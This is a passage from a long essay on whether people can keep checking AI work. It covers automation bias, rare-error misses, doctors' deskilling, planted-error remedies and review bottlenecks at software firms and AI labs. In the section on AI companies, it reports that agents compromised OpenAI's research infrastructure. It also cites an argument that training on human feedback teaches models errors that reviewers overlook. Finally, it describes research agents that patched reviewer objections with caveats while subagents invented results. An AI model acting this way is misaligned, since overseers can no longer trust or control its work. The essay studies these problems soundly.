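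The draws suggest that human ideas rarely win games from the normal starting position against a well-equipped opponent. That matters to someone who wants to become champion, but we can't infer from it whether the engine would have played as well alone.

### The missing match

A direct test would pit an engine that chooses all its own moves against human-assisted opponents with the same hardware, databases and time. Edwards challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw with correspondence masters to prove it. A sceptic in *ELO rating* expects Stockfish to draw every game with three minutes a move, but doesn't know anyone who would bother to try. No such match seems to have been published. The closest thing to a result is Morrow's 2018 remark that copying the engine can earn a fairly decent rating but won't take a player to the top.

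The match should start from positions where one side has an advantage, so that fewer games end in draws. Organisers of engine tournaments choose positions on the border between a win and a draw, and have each engine play both sides. If one engine wins with the stronger side and draws with the weaker, it has outplayed the other.

ICCF has started to try such openings with human-assisted players. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion started by Uski (2025), one participant wrote that 99 per cent of the games would not be draws. That is probably an exaggeration if the starting positions are on the border between a win and a draw. Still, entering an unattended engine in such an event would come close to the right test of whether human players add anything.

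The organisers could also enter a program that restarts the engine on rejected lines. If assisted players beat a plain engine but not this program, their contribution is useful, but software can already replace it. To apply the budget test, the organisers would have to give the program extra hardware worth as much as the players' time.

An easier test doesn't require a match. Players could record the engine's first choice before each move, and researchers could later use a stronger engine to judge the moves where the player chose differently. This is like checking only the analyses that the biologist changed. The later engine might misjudge the same positions as the earlier one, particularly those involving plans that take 40 moves, so a player's move could still be right even if the later engine rated it as worse.

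### From chess to research

Chess has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, so an engine can learn by playing millions of games against itself. The biologist's AI system has no such clear score to learn from, and her colleagues may disagree about whether a finding is important or whether she asked the right question. People may therefore be useful for longer in research, because they can choose the questions and say what matters. We can't estimate how much longer from chess, because chess players never have to do either.

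Research also has more room for improvement than chess. A better idea may not change the result of a drawn game, but it can usually make an experiment more informative. However, better ideas are harder to recognise in research. Edwards confirmed his bishop move with an engine once he gave it the right position, whereas the biologist might need months of new experiments to confirm an unusual explanation for her outliers.

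The effect of time probably carries over. Edwards found his winning idea against Lobanov about twelve years after engines had overtaken the best human players. He would have had little chance of finding it with only a few minutes per move. The biologist's ability to still help a better system may likewise depend on having time to explore the problem with it, rather than only a few minutes to approve its answer.

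## Why do reviewers miss errors, and do they keep the skill to find them?

A reviewer with only a few minutes will miss flaws, but more time may not help much. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and automation takes away the practice they need for taking over.

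Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments, which showed that even highly motivated people can't keep effective attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has the biologist's problem. The factory installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does, so he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

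Taking over is harder still, because an operator who has only watched for a long time may have lost his skill, and he has to step in when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would never have done so. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

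### What lowers the detection rate

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured its effect on 122 items that a system had passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so they were good cases for human review. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 items it had right, but produced no meaningful gain on the other 76, where they adopted an incorrect AI answer more often than not. Showing people the AI's answers therefore lost much of the benefit of sending them these cases.

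Attention also falls over a long watch, but this problem applies to some reviewers more than others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic experiments used signals that appeared briefly, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The biologist can reread an analysis, so she is less like Bainbridge's operator than someone who watches an AI agent work in real time.

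But a reviewer's mind can still wander while she reads. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with simulated baggage screening. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. It matters a good deal in breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

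### A better system can have a worse reviewer

A more reliable AI system produces fewer flaws, so the prevalence effect should make its reviewer miss a larger share of them. Suppose she misses 10 per cent of flaws when half of the outputs are flawed, and 40 per cent when only 1 per cent are. The reviewed work is still better, because the share of outputs with an undetected flaw falls from 5 to 0.4 per cent. But that is a 12.5-fold reduction, while the share of outputs with any flaw falls 50-fold. Her review also adds less, since there are fewer flaws to find and she finds a smaller share of them.

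The reviewer in Lijo's model also caught less as the system improved, but that was because she had sensibly decided to spend less time checking. The prevalence effect is harder to manage. Chen and Howe report that making people search for longer doesn't reduce their misses when the search is difficult, so a laboratory can't rely on a minimum review time to prevent them.

Part of the effect occurs because people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, so they miss more but also raise fewer false alarms. This is reasonable up to a point, because a faint shadow on a scan is less likely to be a tumour if tumours are rare. In the review formula, the false rejection rate falls along with the detection rate, which makes up for some of the loss. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people also become worse at telling a target from its background.

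Most of this evidence comes from people looking for letters, weapons or tumours in images. Finding a wrong assumption in a statistical analysis isn't a visual search, so the effect could be larger or smaller for the biologist.

### Output that looks right

Flaws are also easier to miss when the work around them looks competent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. When participants missed the hidden defects, they had made generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had. They were often highly confident anyway, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has checked the right thing.

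AI training could make such errors more common. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback teaches an AI system to produce research that looks correct to human judges. If the judges penalise the errors they notice, the errors that remain will tend to be those that people overlook. They may also be unlike the mistakes reviewers know from their colleagues' work. The paper does not measure this effect, and it grants that many errors in AI-produced research are still fairly easy to catch. The argument should also apply less to systems that learn from results a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

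### Do doctors lose the skill?

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine does the work and they no longer practise it. A deskilled reviewer would miss errors even when paying full attention.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

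The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study can't show that AI caused the decline, because other things changed at the same time. Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included. Busier doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

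Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. That could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

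The colonoscopies done *with* AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, also lower than the 28.4 per cent before AI, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had become less skilled, the AI didn't fully make up for it. A change in patients or workload would also have lowered both figures.

Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, but at least two other studies have looked for it and not found it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas in the Polish study and growths of at least 5 millimetres in the Norwegian one. Because these measures differ, figures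 are comparable only within a row.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant loss, but the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise and is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

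Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Norwegian doctors were tested when they no longer had AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors who are used to AI look less carefully on days without it, then recover once it has gone for good. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against this explanation. One centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline, though the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

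Together, the three studies give little reason to think that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. A doctor using this kind of AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel herself, so she keeps practising most of the skill. The studies are less reassuring about the biologist, because an AI system that does the whole analysis leaves the biologist with much less practice.

Experiments on mental work are more worrying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their performance at first, but they then did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the Polish study. The trials don't show that experts lose skills they have built up over decades, since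 people who give up sooner may still know how to do the task. But giving up easily is a serious fault in a reviewer, who may have to work through several dull explanations for an odd number before she finds the flaw.

### Do the remedies work?

Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at made no difference, and neither did splitting the image into two halves. A forced delay before answering didn't remove the effect. Filming people made them find more targets overall, but they still missed a larger share when targets were rare. Having two people search has had mixed results.

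**Planting known errors** has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of the displays. In another round, they added 50 displays with feedback. For some students, all the added displays contained a T and were scattered among the real ones. For others, half contained a T and all 50 came in a single block. In both versions, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays without raising more false alarms. However, they had a fifth more displays to search, saw three seconds of feedback after each added display, and took slightly longer to decide that no T was present (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

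But in later experiments in the same paper, when people had to look for both Ts and Os, planting helped mainly with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes rather than making them examine more of the display. Planting known kinds of error may therefore do little to help a laboratory's reviewers find new kinds.

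Chen and Howe tested whether planting targets in scans would be a better use of radiologists' time than having two people read each scan. They used artificial images, and their participants were students or other young adults. Each person read the same number of images under both methods. With planting, only one person read each ordinary image, and images with planted targets filled the time saved. Readers found more targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. They also took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but decided they couldn't recommend one.

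Airport security software already plants images of weapons in X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener immediately when she spots one. The results also give the airport an estimate of her detection rate, which most organisations don't have for their human reviewers. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted, as Chen and Howe did, may avoid that problem.

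**Feedback on outcomes** has less direct support. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis of past experiments suggested that teams did better when people learned the correct answers, but the difference could have been due to chance. Chen and Howe describe a visual search experiment in which 2 per cent of 1,000 displays had a target. The experiment interrupted these with 400 extra displays, half of which had a target, and gave feedback only on the extra ones. People no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms and had 40 per cent more displays to search. Becker and colleagues concluded from their last experiment that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

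**Judging first**, or committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, doesn't fully protect a reviewer from the AI's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each, first alone and then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1. The suggestions helped less experienced physicians. But when the right diagnosis wasn't among them, physicians often failed to improve or did worse. Every physician judged first, so the study can't show whether doing so reduced the harm from wrong suggestions.

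The small trial of sleep specialists compared the two orders, and the specialists were more accurate but slower when AI help came after their own assessment. For longer tasks this order could be too slow to be practical, since a reviewer who worked out the whole answer first would save no time. She could instead commit to a few things before seeing the AI's answer, such as which data points she would exclude and roughly what result she expects.

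Rotating reviewers is an obvious response if attention fades after half an hour, but flaws would be just as rare, so a fresh reviewer would still face the prevalence effect. Bainbridge proposed automatic alarms and better displays for monitoring.

**Practice without AI** is meant to preserve skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, but she didn't test either idea. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought operators should use it to learn general ways of solving problems.

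The Polish doctors did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so if AI caused the fall in detection, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Practising on real cases can also harm the people who depend on the result. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 39.5 per cent of patients with AI and 36.3 per cent after giving it up. If AI accounts for that gap, these doctors would miss the growths of about three more patients in every 100 when working without it.

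A better display can make review faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when an AI agent presented a long list of its steps. With a new interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. The time saved is a benefit if people still catch as many errors, but the extra confidence could lead them to check less.

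Rewards may also help, without adding cases to review. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. Prevalence still affected their performance more than reward did.

### The augmentation side's reply

Someone who expects people to go on improving AI's work can reply that organisations can raise the detection rate by changing how often reviewers meet an error, when they see the AI's answer and what they are told to look for. Many of the failures above come from giving people a job that Bainbridge called impossible in 1983.

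Some evidence on skills also supports the reply. The inexperienced Norwegians did no worse after using AI than before. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained without it. The study had only six doctors and did not assign them randomly, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that AI can teach people what to look for.

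But these remedies become less worthwhile as the AI improves. Suppose the biologist's laboratory has to review 1,000 analyses anyway, 20 of them flawed. It would have to plant another 89 flawed analyses for a tenth of those she sees to be flawed. Reviewing the planted ones at 20 dollars each would cost 1,780 dollars, plus the work of making the errors and keeping them out of the published results. If planting raised her detection rate from 30 to 60 per cent, she would catch six more real flaws, worth 6,000 dollars.

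If only two of the 1,000 analyses were flawed, the laboratory would need to plant 109 errors, at a cost of 2,180 dollars. The same rise in her detection rate would save only 600 dollars on average. Planting would be worth the expense if a missed flaw cost the laboratory 10,000 dollars instead of 1,000, but she would be reviewing more than 50 planted errors for every real one.

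## What happens to review when AI does most of the research and coding?

AI also increases the number of analyses the biologist has to review. A system that drafts an analysis in minutes can produce more in a week than she can read. Even if her review improves every analysis she reads, the laboratory can produce reviewed analyses only as fast as she can review them.

### The speed limit

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, of which 10 went on review. If AI did everything else instantly and review still took 10 hours, the project would be ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI could speed it up. More generally, if review took a share *r* of the original time and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, then

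speed-up = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *s*)

If review takes up 10 per cent of a project's time (*r* = 10 per cent), making the rest ten times as fast speeds up the whole project 5.3 times. Making the rest a hundred times as fast speeds up the project 9.2 times, and review then takes up 92 per cent of the project's time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The limit also applies to a laboratory that runs many projects at once. With ten hours a week for review, the biologist can spend an hour on each of ten analyses. If the system produces twenty, she has half an hour for each.

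Halving the time a reviewer spends on each draft can greatly increase the number of flawed drafts she misses. In the example from Lijo's model, a reviewer checks 100 drafts, ten of them flawed, for about 12 minutes each and misses about one flawed draft. If she has to check 200 drafts of the same quality in the same total time, she misses about six, so doubling the output raises the number of undetected flaws more than sixfold.

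She has to check less unless she slows the system down, asks colleagues to share the reviewing or gives some of the checking to another AI.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

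By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. About 90 per cent carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled.

The table turns the percentages that He and colleagues report into approximate counts, with the total for early 2025 set at 100.

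| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a colleague | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a colleague who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any colleague | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |

The reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but they couldn't keep up, and the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of these may have followed a careful reading, but the median reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment.

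The company therefore added reviewers, checked less and automated much of the checking. AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones on average, possibly because they were narrower in scope. At this company, the AI-written changes were larger than the others.

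When AI writes the code, reviewing a change can also cost as much as writing it. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer's time costs $80 an hour, 15 minutes of review costs $20.

People still contributed by directing the AI. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests when they started using it, and about twice as many after nine months. They may have been learning which tasks to give it and how to describe them. But the AI models also improved over those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In its older code, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

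### Did quality suffer?

The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If human review had been catching many serious errors, we might expect reverts to rise once nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer.

The merge rate is weak evidence because it measures how many changes pass review, and the company had changed its review process. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after a change has gone into the product. But they miss problems that nobody notices or that someone repairs with a new change.

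The revert rate can also stay flat even if review was useful. Suppose 5 per cent of changes used to be flawed and reviewers caught 60 per cent of the flaws, so 2 per cent of changes shipped with a flaw. If AI then reduced the share of flawed changes to 3 per cent, but hurried reviewers caught only a third of the flaws, 2 per cent would still ship with a flaw. The company would see no improvement, although reviewing to its old standard would have cut the figure to 1.2 per cent.

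Other explanations give more support to dropping human review. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors people used to catch, or people may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts.

The increase in bug fixes is harder to interpret. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer was submitting 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be for old bugs that developers finally had time for, or for new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. This is some evidence against the idea that AI introduced the bugs, but the researchers couldn't see whether a fix changed the same files as the AI-written code.

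He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but that slower damage remains possible, for example if the code has become harder to maintain. This reading is fair, and it gives some support to Nielsen's view that an organisation can remove much human review without harm. To learn more, the company could trace each serious defect to the change that caused it and check how that change was reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues have proposed such retrospectives for AI laboratories. If defects were just as common in changes that people had commented on as in similar changes that only an AI had reviewed, the comments probably weren't preventing many defects.

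### More code than software

A pull request is only one step towards software people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared output at several steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers recorded 40 per cent more changes with tools that complete lines of code, 140 per cent more once they also had interactive assistants, and 180 per cent more with agents that work on their own.

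The increase in output was smaller at the later stages of software development. Developers with AI started about 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases than those without, according to MIT Sloan. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reports increases of 741 per cent in lines of code, 65 per cent in pull requests and 20 per cent in releases. On either figure for releases, finished software increased far less than the amount of code.

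Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which AI's work is of limited use without human work to go with it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. To see what 0.25 means, take the standard formula with this elasticity and, purely for illustration, give the two inputs equal weight:

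output = (½ · *A*⁻³ + ½ · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the AI's work and *H* is human work, and both start at 1. If people do the same amount of work as before, output rises by 24 per cent when AI does three times as much, and by only 26 per cent when AI does an unlimited amount.

Amdahl's law has the same form with an elasticity of 0.5. If review took half of the original time, the law would let output at most double, so the estimate by Demirer and colleagues implies a tighter limit. However, their estimate reflects the tools and working methods that developers had at the time, and it could rise if AI takes over testing and release as well as coding.

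The bottleneck may be a step other than review, since people also have to decide what to build, agree with colleagues and fit the parts together before a release. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. Perhaps many of the new apps weren't worth making. If so, good human judgment about what to build was scarce, and more error-checking wouldn't have helped. But people have only so much time for apps, so total use might not have risen even if the new ones were better.

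### Inside the AI companies

AI companies are an important test case because they have the newest systems and know them best. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* how it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human code review has become the bottleneck there, and Anthropic itself compares the situation to Amdahl's law.

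Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research fits this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the company's merged code and that AI makes its research significantly faster, though Anthropic doesn't believe it is twice as fast. If AI made some parts of the research five times as fast and left the rest unchanged, an overall speed-up of less than two would mean that the unchanged parts took more than 37.5 per cent of the original time. Those parts include waiting for experiments to run as well as human review.

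In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development by the company's own measure, which Bodkin and colleagues describe. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The definition therefore requires human involvement, but the person doesn't have to understand the work to approve it, so the figure doesn't show whether their approval improves the result.

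Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, writes that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that people there now have to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model, to read what the first has produced. He adds that people still read the code about one model generation earlier. These are remarks by individuals, but Bodkin and colleagues also found that people now write fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. Part of that decline could be because AI writes longer code for the same job.

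OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing but review would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

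They were also steering the agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This suggests that an organisation would lose a good deal if it handed over such tasks and checked only the result. But the agents might have succeeded without some of these interventions, since a researcher may step in because she has changed her mind or grown impatient. The figure also relies on an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

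OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents write. That small share is weak evidence of who decides, because choosing between two experiments takes far fewer words than programming one.

Agents have also replaced some informal human checks. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers probably get help faster now, but a colleague helping with an error message might also have asked why they were running the experiment.

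OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 for security reasons. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused some training for two weeks. In August it restricted Astra to more secure environments, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent the following week. Increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. Slowing one system therefore doesn't necessarily give reviewers less to review, because its computing power can go to other systems.

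Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which an independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI help. If they can't, development of that contribution stops until they can. The researchers expect the prospect of an audit to improve ordinary review too, citing an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

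No AI company has adopted such a system, as far as Bodkin and colleagues know. It would also depend on people still being able to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers used AI while learning a new programming library. On average, these developers didn't work significantly faster, and they came away worse at reading and debugging code, which are the skills a code reviewer needs.

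### A hundred minutes to write a paper

Research teams can run out of time to review even when everyone is in the same room. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave twelve researchers, working in three teams, 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The teams could use several AI systems, and an observer in each team recorded what people did with the AI's output.

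The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted the output once and modified it five times. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Sankaran and Banerjee point out that people may have judged some of these outputs privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record the decision. The log therefore isn't proof that the teams used these outputs without checking them.

The participants' comments are more informative. Two teams admitted that they had pressed on instead of vetting the work. All three struggled to absorb everything the AI produced and to combine what each member had done separately with an AI. Claude wrote one team a summary full of abbreviations that only the person who had prompted it could follow. A reviewer may therefore need to understand a colleague's conversation with an AI before judging the result.

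One team decided after about half an hour not to use AI to design its experiment. This resembles reviewing only the steps that are hard to undo, because a bad design would have spoiled all the later work. The team apparently thought its own contribution mattered most in choosing what to test.

The study can't show whether they were right. It had no teams working without AI, and a 100-minute deadline would make anyone check less. Nobody scored the teams' papers, so the study's subtitle, which says the research didn't work, goes further than the evidence. The study is best read as a description of how checking can break down under pressure.

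### Agents with a whole research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious arrangement, in which a researcher hands an entire question to an AI agent and judges the result. Researchers supplied the central questions of two unpublished papers they had written and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives an unfamiliar kind of data.

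An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 worth of AI use and separate computing power for experiments. It couldn't look up the answers because the original papers weren't yet public. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and the repair of failing computers, with only logistical help. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' first attempts, but dropped the best ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six ideas in the first 14 hours, rejected them all and spent the rest of its time arguing that no such detector was possible.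 Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents in the study could submit drafts to a separate AI reviewer and to outside reviewing tools. The AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the agent had picked its examples by hand. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to rethink the project, so the main flaws remained and the reviews achieved little.

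They did better with factual errors. In five cases, an agent doing part of the work invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it. These are only the cases the researchers found in the logs, but they fit the idea that AI can check whether a number is right sooner than it can judge whether a study is worth doing.

We can't tell how good the AI reviewers were overall, because both papers were bad. A reviewer who rejects everything would have looked equally perceptive. Measuring the AI reviewers' false rejection rate would require testing them on good papers too.

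People chose the questions at the start of these projects and judged the worth of the answers at the end. The experiment doesn't show whether an expert could have rescued the papers by telling the agent on the second day to run a proper test of its first idea. Since OpenAI's researchers intervene in much shorter tasks, stepping in during the work seems a more promising use of an expert's time than reading the finished paper.

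Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They studied only two papers, and the graders had their own answers to defend and knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions, so the failures weren't unique to Opus 4.8. But more capable models have come out since, and forecasts in this area have a poor record. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to hit engineering errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved all but one.

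Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues mention experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small language models more efficient to train and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. Once a person has chosen the score, the agent can try hundreds of ideas without anyone reviewing each one. Mathematics with machine-checked proofs is the extreme case. Neither of the two NeurIPS questions had a score that the agent could have used to detect that it was on the wrong track.

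Ordinary peer review is a poor substitute for such a score. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. This inconsistency matters more when papers take little effort to produce. If a mediocre paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues therefore put little weight on the AI-written papers that have passed peer review, since a developer can report the acceptances and leave out the rejections.

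Their own graders were much better informed because they had spent months on the same questions. That kind of review is slow. If an expert needs two days to grade a paper that takes an agent six days to write, she can keep up with only three agents. The graders had also learned to judge the answers by doing the research themselves, which nobody will have done for a question that goes straight to an agent.

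## Can people check work that they could not have produced?

The experts who rejected the two AI-written NeurIPS papers had worked on the same questions for months. If checking always took that much preparation, people could supervise AI only on work they could do themselves. But people often check things they couldn't have made. For example, someone who couldn't design a lock can tell whether a key opens it, though probably not whether a burglar could pick it.

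### Easier than doing it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike argued that evaluating work is easier than generating it. He was describing OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do most of the research on making AI safe while people evaluated the results. The plan depends on evaluation being much easier, because otherwise people would save little effort by delegating.

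The clearest examples come from mathematics and computing. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check.

A program is easy to check if there is a complete test for it. Suppose a program has to give the number of days in any month from 1900 to 2100. It has only 2,412 possible inputs, so someone who can't program could compare every output with a calendar.

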